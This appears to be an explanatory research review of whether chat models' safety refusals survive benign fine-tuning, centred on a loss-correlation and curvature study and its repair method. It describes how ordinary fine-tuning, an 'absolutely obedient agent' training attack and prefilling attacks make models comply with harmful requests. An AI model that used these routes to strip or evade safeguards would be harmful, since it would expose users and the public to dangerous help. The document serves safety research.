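# Comparing a fine-tuned model's responses with the original model's to test whether its safety mechanisms survive

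## Fine-tuning, refusals and the ways of comparing two models

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general chat model to a particular job, such as tutoring or answering a company's customers. These chat models usually refuse requests for dangerous help, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. To check for this, researchers give the same harmful and harmless prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning and measure how similar the two versions are. Some take high similarity on the harmful prompts as a sign that the safety mechanism is still intact. Whether they are right depends on what they compare and how they define "intact".

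### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A large language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a large body of text. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at this stage as having broad knowledge of language and the world but no ability to follow instructions and no safety guardrails. Developers add both through alignment, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good answers, or on human preferences between answers, until it helps with most requests and declines harmful ones.

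Later fine-tuning is more training of much the same kind. Each example pairs an input *u* with a target answer *a*, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower −log *p*(*a* | *u*) across the examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced an alternative that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and additions of rank 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Keeping the original weights fixed does not guarantee safety, because the model answers users with the additions in place.

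The term "base model" causes confusion in this literature. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* uses it for whatever model a fine-tune, an adapter or a quantized (numerically compressed) version came from, which makes it a relative term. On that site, the staff member sbrandeis, in *Add `base_model` metadata*, marked the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a fine-tune of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. If someone then fine-tunes the Instruct model, the Instruct model becomes the base model for the new version. Papers also differ in which model they call "base". Hsiung and colleagues write "Llama-2-7B-Base" for a pretrained model, while Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, use "base" for the aligned chat model. A reader who confuses the two meanings will think Bach and colleagues are steering a model back toward the safety of a pretrained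 model, which had none.

In this report, a pretrained model is one that has had no alignment training. The original model is the aligned chat model from which fine-tuning starts, and the fine-tuned model is the result. Benign fine-tuning uses data that contain no harmful requests or answers.

### Refusals, and how benign data weaken them

A refusal is an answer that declines to give the help asked for. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into four kinds: refusal, compliance, incoherent text, and deflection, meaning a lecture or a safe alternative without the requested help. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with the help asked for, is therefore not 100% minus the refusal rate. If a model starts producing incoherent text, its refusal rate can fall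 without any rise in harmful compliance.

A chat model may also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as lacking an ability or finding the request too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 groups of refusals by the direction that each corresponds to in a model's internal states. It finds that the directions for safety and content-policy refusals are closer to each other than to the directions for those other kinds. Counting every "I can't" as safety behaviour would mix safety refusals with unrelated ones.

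This line of work began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 330 harmful instructions before and after a single pass of training on ordinary instruction data. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, did slightly less damage. The tests before and after training used the same system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the user's message), so a change of prompt cannot explain the rise.

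The effect also occurs in later models, though not with every dataset. Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and the original model refused. After 200 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca, it began its answer with a numbered plan. It still refused after the same amount of training on math word problems instead.

### Lost, or no longer acted on

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its alignment, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. They did not test which explanation was right, and the numbers above could not have shown it. A model may refuse less because its internal states no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may answer harmful requests even though its states still separate them as well as before. Cao and colleagues point out that a refusal rate does not distinguish these conditions,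 although they call for different repairs.

If fine-tuning has removed the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the developer has to teach it again, and any monitor that looks for signs of a harmful request in the model's internal states has probably stopped working too. If the model can still tell them apart but no longer refuses the harmful ones, the monitor may still work, and a small amount of retraining may be enough to restore refusals.

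Some experiments restored a model's refusals with only ten training examples. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. The examples contained no openly harmful content, but Qi and colleagues had designed them as an attack to undo alignment. The model's safety score, the share of harmful prompts that did not produce a harmful answer, fell from 100% to 0%. Training the model on ten harmful instructions paired with the original model's refusals then raised the score to about 99%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used ten safety examples to restore refusals after benign fine-tuning, and restored some of them just by starting the answer with an apology.

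Ten examples seem too few to rebuild a whole understanding of harm, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the knowledge had survived but the model had stopped applying it. They call this spurious forgetting. The inference is plausible, but the score alone is not enough to support it, because a model that had learned from the ten examples to refuse everything would also have scored close to 100%.

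Factual knowledge allows a cleaner demonstration, because an experimenter can control exactly what a model has seen. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones only. With a suitable choice of new facts, recall of some old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although the old facts never reappeared in training, so the model must have retained them. Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moves all the old facts' internal representations in the same direction, hiding them without scrambling them. Longer training then slowly erased the facts. A developer who tested recall only at its lowest point would have concluded that the facts were already lost. This isn't evidence that refusals behave the same way, but it does show that a low score at one moment is compatible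 with knowledge being either hidden or erased.

### Five things to compare

Besides comparing refusal rates, researchers can compare two models at several stages of processing a request. A model first turns the request into internal states, which are long lists of numbers computed for every token at every layer. Researchers can compare these states directly or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as harmfulness from them. The model then uses the state at the last position to compute its next-token probabilities. KL divergence and total variation measure how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. The model generates text by picking one token after another, and a judge, usually another language model, gives that text a label such as refusal or compliance.

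Comparing labels is the coarsest of these methods, and also the closest to what a developer worries about. It doesn't require access to the weights, so Qi and colleagues could use it to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI keeps private.

The remaining object of comparison is the loss on a fixed text, for which the model writes nothing at all. The researcher supplies the text and records how well the model predicts it. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the average loss per token is

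$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the *i*-th. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.05 per token, and a loss of 1.5 to about 0.22. Lower loss means that the model finds the text more likely.

With losses from both models on a set of texts, one can compute their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation:

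$$r = \frac{\sum_x (L_o(x)-\bar L_o)(L_f(x)-\bar L_f)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (L_o(x)-\bar L_o)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x (L_f(x)-\bar L_f)^2}}$$

Here *o* marks the original model, *f* the fine-tuned one, and a bar the mean over all texts. Take three prompts and two imaginary fine-tuned models:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | *r* with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | |
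| Fine-tuned model P | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned model Q | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The original model's losses differ from their mean by −1, 0 and 1, and model P's differ from theirs by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The products of these differences add up to 1, and the denominator is √2 × √0.5 = 1, so *r* = 1. The correlation is perfect even though the two models' losses differ by a factor of two on every prompt. Model Q has the same three values in another order, and the correlation drops to 0.5. Adding a constant to all of a model's losses, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, does not change the Pearson correlation, so it measures the pattern across prompts but not the level of the losses.

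### Similar outputs and similar insides

Loss, probabilities, text and labels describe a model's output, while internal states describe how the model produces it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls closeness of outputs functional similarity and closeness of internal states representational similarity. The survey covers functional measures for classifiers. Next-token prediction is a form of classification, since the model chooses among the tokens in its vocabulary, but generating a whole answer fits that description only loosely.

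If two models give different outputs for the same inputs, their internal states must differ somewhere, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with dissimilar internal states can still give similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that high functional similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, which is directly relevant to safety tests.

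Two models can give nearly identical outputs without having similar internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad family of models that includes the usual kind of language model. When two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations match up to a linear transformation, provided that the representations use all their dimensions. This guarantee does not extend to nearly equal probabilities. The paper constructs pairs of models for which the KL divergence shrinks toward zero while no linear transformation connects the representations. It also reports markedly dissimilar representations in ordinary image classifiers that performed about equally well.

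The theorem is probably less worrying than it first appears when the comparison is between a chat model and a fine-tuned version of it. The two models share almost all their training, and short fine-tuning seems unlikely to rearrange everything inside the model while leaving its outputs unchanged. However, this reason to expect similar internals comes from how the fine-tuned model was made, and the measured similarity of the outputs does not establish that the internals are similar.

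### Why the test needs both harmful and benign prompts

If two models agree closely on harmful prompts, fine-tuning may have spared the safety behaviour, or it may have changed very little of anything. The measure of agreement might also be high for almost any two related models. The result shows that fine-tuning spared the responses to harmful prompts in particular only if the models differ more on benign prompts. The choice of benign prompts also matters, because those from the same collection as the training data should show a large change whatever happened to the safety behaviour.

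Benign prompts also show whether a model refuses indiscriminately, which Zheng and colleagues' safety score does not rule out. They help check what a probe detects as well. Cao and colleagues include harmless requests written to look harmful, because a classifier that responds to alarming words could otherwise be mistaken for one that detects harmful intent.

### Four meanings of structural preservation

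Structural preservation is the claim that the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive fine-tuning, whether or not the model still refuses. Researchers have applied it to at least four different findings.

Bach and colleagues test whether safety mechanisms survive fine-tuning partly by comparing the ordering of losses. Across six models, they found correlations above 0.77 between losses on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, so the prompts that were hard to predict for the original model were largely the same for the fine-tuned one. Although this measure is described as "structural", it is functional, because losses are calculated from the models' outputs.

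Their other evidence concerns local curvature, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model's weights. Bach and colleagues report that this curvature hardly changes for harmful content. Guo and colleagues measure how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small weight changes, and they report a steep rise in the last layers. The two teams measure different quantities on different texts, so both can be correct, but their results together don't support a general claim that curvature is preserved.

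Cao and colleagues ask whether a probe fitted on the original model's internal states still separates harmful from harmless requests in the fine-tuned model. This is much closer to the developer's question of whether the model lost the distinction. However, a model's states can contain information that the model doesn't use.

Guo and colleagues argue that alignment mainly teaches a model to route its existing representations of harmful content to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this routing while the representations remain. A developer would have grounds to expect continued refusals only if the pathway from recognition to refusal still drove the fine-tuned model's answers. Finding that harmfulness can still be read from the model's representations is not enough, because Cao and colleagues found this information fully intact in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

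## A six-model study that correlated losses before and after fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues reported the loss correlations above 0.77 in a preprint posted on 22 November 2025. They infer from those correlations and a measurement of curvature that a model's safety behaviour is still recoverable after fine-tuning, even if the model has begun to answer harmful requests, and they then try to recover it.

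### Losses on harmful and benign texts

Bach and colleagues compared six chat models, from four model families, with fine-tuned versions of the same models. In their standard setup, they trained a model on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions with human-written answers, using rank-32 LoRA adapters on two of the weight matrices in every attention layer. One pass through Dolly in batches of 128 is about 117 weight updates, so this is a fairly light fine-tune.

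They then recorded both models' losses on three sets of texts. The harmful set was HEx-PHI, the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues had compiled for their own tests, with 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. The benign sets were 200 test examples from Dolly and 200 from Alpaca. For each set they computed the Pearson correlation *r* between the two lists of losses:

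| Model | Harmful (HEx-PHI) | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.995 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.994 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.992 | −0.055 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.799 | 0.199 | 0.291 |
| Mistral v3 7B | 0.771 | 0.087 | 0.167 |

Every model has a much higher correlation on the harmful set than on either benign one. The correlations on the harmful set are all above 0.77, but they differ considerably between models. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one list of losses that a straight-line fit to the other explains. On harmful text, that share is 99% for Llama 3 8B but only 59% for Mistral.

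The benign columns are arguably the stranger part of the table. Several of their correlations are within about 0.07 of zero, which is typical of unrelated lists of 200 values. One would normally expect a text that was hard to predict before 117 updates to remain harder than average afterwards.

Bach and colleagues also report average losses, here for three of the models, with the original model's value first and the fine-tuned model's second:

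| Model | Harmful | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.35 → 10.10 | 3.07 → 1.14 | 3.36 → 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.54 → 8.09 | 1.95 → 1.24 | 1.82 → 1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.11 → 11.96 | 3.75 → 1.24 | 3.49 → 1.00 |

Harmful text has a far higher loss than benign text in both versions of each model, and Bach and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of text may occupy separate regions of the loss landscape. A loss of 8.54 means a typical probability of about 0.0002 per token, which is remarkably low for plain English. Bach and colleagues describe HEx-PHI as a set of instructions but don't specify whether they measured the loss on the instructions or on answers to them. That choice affects what we can infer about refusals from the correlation.

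The harmful losses also fell, by 0.45 in Llama 3 8B, which makes each token about 1.6 times as likely on average, and by 1.25 in Llama-2 7B, which makes each token about 3.5 times as likely. The correlation is close to 1 in both models because the pattern of losses across prompts did not change much.

### The shape of the loss around each model

Those losses describe each model at its current weights. Bach and colleagues also wanted to know how the loss would change if the weights moved a little, because that determines how easily further training could push the model back toward refusing. The loss as a function of the weights, called the loss landscape, has billions of dimensions, so they examined a two-dimensional slice of it.

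To choose the slice, they computed the gradient of the loss on a fixed set of examples, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They multiplied its components by one set of random factors to get a direction *d*₁, and by another set to get *d*₂. They describe the two directions as approximately orthogonal, which would follow if the random factors averaged about zero, but they don't give the distribution.

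They then built a grid of 20 by 20 altered models, with weights

$$\theta_{i,j} = \theta + \lambda_i d_1 + \lambda_j d_2,$$

where each λ runs from −0.01 to 0.01, and measured the loss of all 400 on the same 32 examples. Plotting those losses as heights gives a surface. They made one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model, first with harmful text and then with Alpaca.

The Laplacian measures how a surface curves at each point. On a grid with spacing *h*, the usual estimate compares a point with its four neighbours:

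$$\nabla^2 L_{i,j} \approx \frac{L_{i+1,j}+L_{i-1,j}+L_{i,j+1}+L_{i,j-1}-4L_{i,j}}{h^2}$$

If the loss at a point is 8 and its neighbours have losses of 9, 9, 8.5 and 8.5, the numerator is 35 − 32 = 3. A positive value means that the point lies lower than its surroundings on average, as in a valley, and a negative value means that it lies higher. Bach and colleagues correlated the Laplacians of the two surfaces across the grid and turned the result into a percentage:

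$$\text{StructDiff} = \left(1 - \left|\operatorname{corr}(\nabla^2 L_o, \nabla^2 L_f)\right|\right) \times 100\%$$

For Llama 3 8B, StructDiff was 1.46% on harmful text and 20.37% on Alpaca, which correspond to absolute correlations of about 0.985 and 0.796. For the same model after LoRA fine-tuning, the values in an appendix figure are 12.79% and 71.98%, or absolute correlations of about 0.872 and 0.280. In both cases, the curvature pattern changed less on harmful text. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the correlation, StructDiff would also be 0% if every valley in the surface had become an equally sharp ridge, but the plotted surfaces show no sign of this.

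On harmful text, StructDiff is almost nine times as high in the LoRA figure as in the main one. This gap is hard to interpret because Bach and colleagues don't say how they trained the model in the main figure. The results also come from one model, one pair of directions and 32 examples, with no estimate of how much they would vary with another random seed. Cross-sections for Qwen 2.5 7B look similar, with nearly parallel curves for harmful text and diverging ones for the benign sets.

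In a later version, Bach and colleagues add statistics on the height difference between the surfaces, which is the fine-tuned model's loss minus the original's at each grid point. The median difference is nearly the same for harmful text (−0.321) as for benign text (−0.330), but the benign differences vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.810 against 0.387. Bach and colleagues state that the absolute differences are smaller for harmful text at every percentile they list, but the 60th percentile in their table is 0.388 for harmful text and 0.380 for benign. The evidence for preservation therefore comes mostly from the pattern of the surface, and much less from its height.

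### Shifted, not erased

Bach and colleagues conclude that safety behaviours are "not erased but shifted to less influential regions of the parameter space". They also propose that these behaviours occupy a functionally distinct region of the loss landscape, which task fine-tuning largely preserves.

The most charitable way to reconcile "shifted" with "undisturbed" is that the loss landscape for harmful text has kept its shape while the model has moved to a different point on it. A modest change to the weights could then bring the model back to a point where it refuses. The measurements fit this reading, but they do not locate the less influential regions or show how much any weight influences refusals. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found no directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, because those that amplified safe behaviour also amplified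 useful behaviour.

### A repair that raises the loss on harmful text

If the safety behaviour is still within reach, a developer should be able to restore it without undoing the useful training. Bach and colleagues set this up with two sets of examples. The retain set comes from the benign fine-tuning data, and the forget set contains harmful text from HEx-PHI. The repair looks for weights that make the harmful text as unlikely as possible while the benign loss rises by no more than a small allowance ε, which they set to 0.1:

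$$\max_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_f) + \varepsilon$$

Here θ_f stands for the fine-tuned model's weights. Simply following the gradient of the harmful loss upward could wreck the benign task, because a small change to some weights raises the benign loss a great deal. The Hessian *H* of the benign loss, a matrix of its second derivatives, records how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Near a point where training has flattened the benign loss, a step Δ raises it by roughly ½ΔᵀHΔ. If *g* is the gradient of the harmful loss, the step that raises the harmful loss most for a given cost to the benign one points along

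$$\Delta = H^{-1} g.$$

Suppose a model had two weights, the benign loss had a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the harmful loss rose at a rate of 1 along both. A plain gradient step of (1, 1) would raise the harmful loss by about 2 and the benign loss by ½(100 + 1) = 50.5. Multiplying the step by the inverse curvature gives (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful loss by about 1 and the benign loss by about 0.5. The developer therefore keeps half of the wanted increase in harmful loss and a hundredth of the unwanted increase in benign loss.

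A real Hessian is far too large to compute or invert. Bach and colleagues change only the LoRA weights, which shrinks the problem, and approximate the inverse with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method. It takes a few trial steps, records how much the gradient changed after each one, and estimates the curvature from those changes. Ten records were enough. The researchers also mix harmful examples into this estimate, so their matrix is not purely the benign Hessian of the formula. They shrink the LoRA weights slightly at every step to prevent overcorrection. They run the whole procedure three times, and estimating the curvature takes six to seven minutes per round on one H100 GPU.

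The method needs more harmful text than the headline figure of 50 examples. It uses those 50 to compute the gradient *g* and another 256 to estimate the curvature, for a total of 306 of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions.

### What the repaired models did

The safety test used 382 prompts from AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. A guard model and human reviewers judged the answers. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Higher scores are better on both. Each cell gives the results for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order.

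| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | Loss on Dolly | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4 / 25.5 / 3.0 | 1.9 / 1.2 / 1.3 | 75.2 / 72.4 / 76.5 | 45.5 / 39.0 / 43.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 / 24.7 / 1.5 | 3.6 / 1.2 / 1.4 | 76.4 / 60.2 / 75.1 | 56.3 / 44.5 / 53.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 / 21.4 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 20.1 / 19.6 / 22.1 | 37.2 / 32.3 / 36.8 |

The repair removed most or all of the harmful compliance, and the models lost little of what they had learned from Dolly. On the other two utility tests, science questions and toxic text detection, the repaired models scored between 0.8 points below and 7 points above the fine-tuned ones. On five of six reasoning tests, the repaired Llama-2 7B also gained more from five worked examples in the prompt than the models it was compared with.

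Among the alternatives, SaLoRA came closest. It adds a fixed safety module during fine-tuning, and harmful compliance afterward was 8.1% in Llama-3.1 8B, 3.4% in Qwen and 0% in Llama-2 7B. With Vaccine, which tries to harden a model before fine-tuning, harmful compliance was between 16.7% and 21.3%.

Bach and colleagues then tried a harder test on Llama-3.1 8B. A prefilling attack supplies the first few words of an answer, as if the model had already agreed to help, and the model continues from there. With four tokens prefilled, even the original model complied with 47.4% of the harmful requests. The fine-tuned model complied with 78.4% and the repaired one with 63.0%. The repair did better than any other repair or defence they tested, but it recovered only about half of the safety lost in fine-tuning, compared with 93% on ordinary prompts. So much of the restored safety apparently depends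 on how the answer begins.

They also tested whether the repaired refusals would survive random changes to the weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, had found that aligned models stay safe under small random changes and then lose their safety abruptly once the changes pass a certain size. They call the safe neighbourhood a safety basin, and their VISAGE score measures its average depth:

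$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[100 - S(\alpha)\right]$$

*S*(α) is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed after a random change of relative size α. The average leaves out points where every request succeeds. At α = 0.5, the change is half as large as each layer's weights, far outside the small neighbourhood that StructDiff covers. Peng and colleagues average the score over three random directions.

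For Qwen 2.5 7B, Bach and colleagues report a VISAGE score of 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, 32.1 with SaLoRA and 56.1 after their repair. This means that about 79% of harmful requests succeeded on average in models with weights close to the fine-tuned model's, and 44% in models with weights close to the repaired model's. They give no score for the original Qwen, so we can't tell how much of its safety basin the repair restored.

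Bach and colleagues also tracked the loss correlations during this model's repair. On harmful text, the correlation with the original model was nearly as high when the model was unsafe (0.994) as when it was safe again (0.996), although harmful compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.5%. On Dolly, the correlation rose from 0.014 to 0.460.

### The journal version

A peer-reviewed version appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) in April 2026. It links to its page on OpenReview, the public site that hosts TMLR's review process. Neither version links to code.

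In the new correlation table, Bach and colleagues keep three of the six models. They drop Mistral and Gemma, which had the two lowest correlations on harmful text, and Llama-2 13B. The row for "Llama 3 8B" is now labeled "Llama-3.1 8B", with identical numbers. They also add full fine-tuning and three more benign datasets: CodeAlpaca (programming tasks), MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and SQuAD v2 (reading-comprehension questions).

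| Training | Model | Harmful | CodeAlpaca | MedMCQA | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Llama-2 7B | 0.992 | 0.551 | −0.465 | 0.596 |
| LoRA | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.995 | 0.780 | 0.554 | 0.516 |
| LoRA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.696 | 0.862 | 0.515 |
| Full | Llama-2 7B | 0.852 | 0.396 | 0.597 | 0.649 |
| Full | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.990 | 0.746 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Full | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.941 | 0.363 | 0.012 | 0.312 |

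The extra datasets address an alternative explanation, that fine-tuning on Dolly leaves losses unchanged on any text unlike Dolly. Bach and colleagues argue that all the unfamiliar datasets would then have correlations as high as the harmful one, and they don't. This is evidence against the simplest form of that explanation. The evidence would be stronger if one of the benign datasets had losses close to those of the harmful text, but Bach and colleagues report none that did.

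The new version also compares the repair with two simpler ways of making harmful text unlikely. Plain gradient ascent raised the harmful loss of Llama-3.1 8B from 8.8 to 25.9 but left harmful compliance almost unchanged at 24.5%. A variant that is also meant to keep the benign loss low reached a harmful loss of 44.0 in one of its three settings, but harmful compliance was still 22.0%. The curvature-based repair raised the harmful loss only to 15.5, yet it reduced harmful compliance to 3.0%. As Bach and colleagues point out, raising the loss on harmful text isn't enough to make a model safe.

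Some of the details need checking against code. In the table for this comparison, the unrepaired model's utility scores match the repaired model's in the main table, and the repaired model's scores match those of a different model that had undergone full fine-tuning. The default ε of 0.1 gives harmful compliance of 5.5% in a table of settings but 3.0% in the main results. In both versions, the pseudocode for the repair has a minus sign before *H*⁻¹*g*, while the equation in the text does not. Taken literally, the pseudocode would make harmful text more likely. The reported rise in the harmful loss suggests that the actual program used the correct sign, but someone trying to reproduce the work would have to guess.

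### What the repair adds to the case for preservation

Bach and colleagues argue that the safety mechanism must have survived fine-tuning, because a small, targeted update was enough to restore safe behavior. If fine-tuning had destroyed the mechanism, they say, a developer would have to rebuild it from scratch or make large changes that hurt performance on the task. This is better evidence than the correlations because the update changed what the models do.

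It also has an advantage over retraining on safety examples, which Guo and colleagues and others have used to restore refusals. Those examples contain refusals for the model to copy. The curvature-based repair's objective only makes harmful text less likely, without specifying what the model should write instead. If the repaired models refuse politely and coherently, that behaviour must come from something they already had.

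Bach and colleagues describe the result as meaningful refusals, but this is uncertain because they measure harmful compliance, which also falls if a model dodges a dangerous request or answers it with nonsense. The good GSM8K scores rule out a general breakdown, but they don't show what the models wrote in reply to harmful requests. The study also doesn't test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous.

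The success of the repair does not track the correlation very closely either. In the journal version, Bach and colleagues repair two fully fine-tuned models as well, which makes five in total:

| Model and training | *r* on harmful text | Harmful compliance before and after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.995 | 25.5% → 3.0% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 0.994 | 24.7% → 1.5% | 94% |
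| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 0.992 | 21.4% → 0.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, full | 0.990 | 42.0% → 10.5% | 75% |
| Llama-2 7B, full | 0.852 | 52.0% → 22.5% | 57% |

They correctly point out that the repair worked less well after full fine-tuning, where the correlations are lower. The lowest correlation also goes with the weakest repair. But a drop in correlation from 0.992 to 0.990 goes with a drop in repair from 100% to 75%, and among the three LoRA models, the repair worked better where the correlation was lower. The fully fine-tuned models also started with about twice as much harmful compliance, which could explain the difference without reference to the loss landscape.

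LoRA adds a further difficulty. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so shrinking its additions to zero restores the original model and all its refusals, whatever fine-tuning did to the model's internal workings. The repair shrinks the LoRA weights in every round, which moves the model at least slightly back toward the original, and some results look like a partial return. Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 60.2 to 75.1, close to the original 76.4, and its losses on Dolly began to correlate with the original model's again.

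The repair can't have fully returned the models to their original state, because they kept most of their improvement on Dolly. Still, a developer could get some mixture of restored refusals and retained skill just by scaling the LoRA additions down. Comparing the repair with that simple scaling, at the same loss on Dolly, would isolate the contribution of the preserved curvature, but Bach and colleagues report no such comparison in either version.

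## Why a correlation near one did not mean unchanged refusals

A fine-tuned model's losses can correlate almost perfectly with the original's even when it refuses harmful requests less often, although an exact copy would match the original on both. Bach and colleagues report that their fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.994 on harmful text, yet its harmful compliance rose from 0% to 24.7%. Their results for Llama-2 7B were much the same.

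The Llama 3 correlations are harder to match with compliance rates. In the preprint, Bach and colleagues list correlations for Llama 3 8B but harmful compliance for Llama-3.1 8B, which Meta released as a separate model. The journal version relabels the correlations, but one of its figure captions still attributes the accompanying losses to Llama-3 8B, so it remains unclear which model the correlations describe. If the new label is correct, the model with the highest correlation of the three (0.995) also had the most harmful compliance after fine-tuning (25.5%). Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that refusals survive better as *r* approaches 1.

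For all these pairs, the correlations come from HEx-PHI and the compliance rates from AdvBench, so a model could have kept its refusals on one set and lost them on the other. That seems unlikely, because Qi and colleagues found that models gave more harmful answers to HEx-PHI instructions after similar training.

Repairing the unsafe Qwen model raised *r* from 0.9937 to 0.9959. A developer who wanted to use *r* to flag unsafe models would have to set the threshold between those two values, and the unsafe Llama model's 0.995 already falls between them. The correlation on Dolly changed about 200 times as much during the same repair. Bach and colleagues interpret the final 0.996 as realignment with the original model's behaviour on harmful text, but they don't discuss how little it differs from the value before the repair.

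### Shifts and changes of scale

Part of the explanation is Pearson correlation's insensitivity to shifts and changes of scale, which is easy to prove from the formula. Suppose fine-tuning changes every loss by the same rule, *L_f*(*x*) = *aL_o*(*x*) + *b*, with *a* positive. The mean changes by the same rule, so *b* cancels when we subtract the mean from each loss. If *d*(*x*) is the original loss on text *x* minus the original mean, the fine-tuned model's difference from its own mean is *a* times *d*(*x*), and

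$$r = \frac{a\sum_x d(x)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_x d(x)^2}\; a\sqrt{\sum_x d(x)^2}} = 1.$$

The result is 1 for any *b* and any positive *a*. This matters for refusals because a uniform shift can be large enough to change what a model writes. Take four harmful prompts and, for each, a five-token opening of an answer that complies. In this invented example, fine-tuning makes every opening 2 nats per token more likely:

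| Prompt | Loss before | Probability of the opening before | Loss after | Probability of the opening after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.0017% | 0.2 | 37% |
| B | 2.4 | 0.0006% | 0.4 | 14% |
| C | 2.6 | 0.0002% | 0.6 | 5% |
| D | 3.0 | 0.00003% | 1.0 | 0.7% |

Each probability is *e* to the power of minus five times the loss, so lowering the loss by 2 nats per token multiplies the probability by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. If we count only these four openings, compliance rises from practically zero to an average of 14%, even though the correlation between the two columns of losses is exactly 1.

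Bach and colleagues report smaller average falls in loss on harmful text. But if Qwen's fall of 1.15 nats per token applied to a five-token opening, that opening would still become about 300 times as likely.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare measuring methods. *Cell Counting in Human Endobronchial Biopsies* compared counts of cells per area of a tissue slice with counts per volume of tissue. The two were strongly correlated, but the fitted lines had slopes between 0.0029 and 0.0123, whereas interchangeable methods would have a slope of about 1. The paper explains that correlation is insensitive to both bias and units.

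Researchers in that field usually avoid this problem by looking at the differences directly. A systematic review, *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, found that 85% of the agreement studies it covered used Bland and Altman's limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits if the differences are roughly normally distributed and vary about as much at high values as at low ones.

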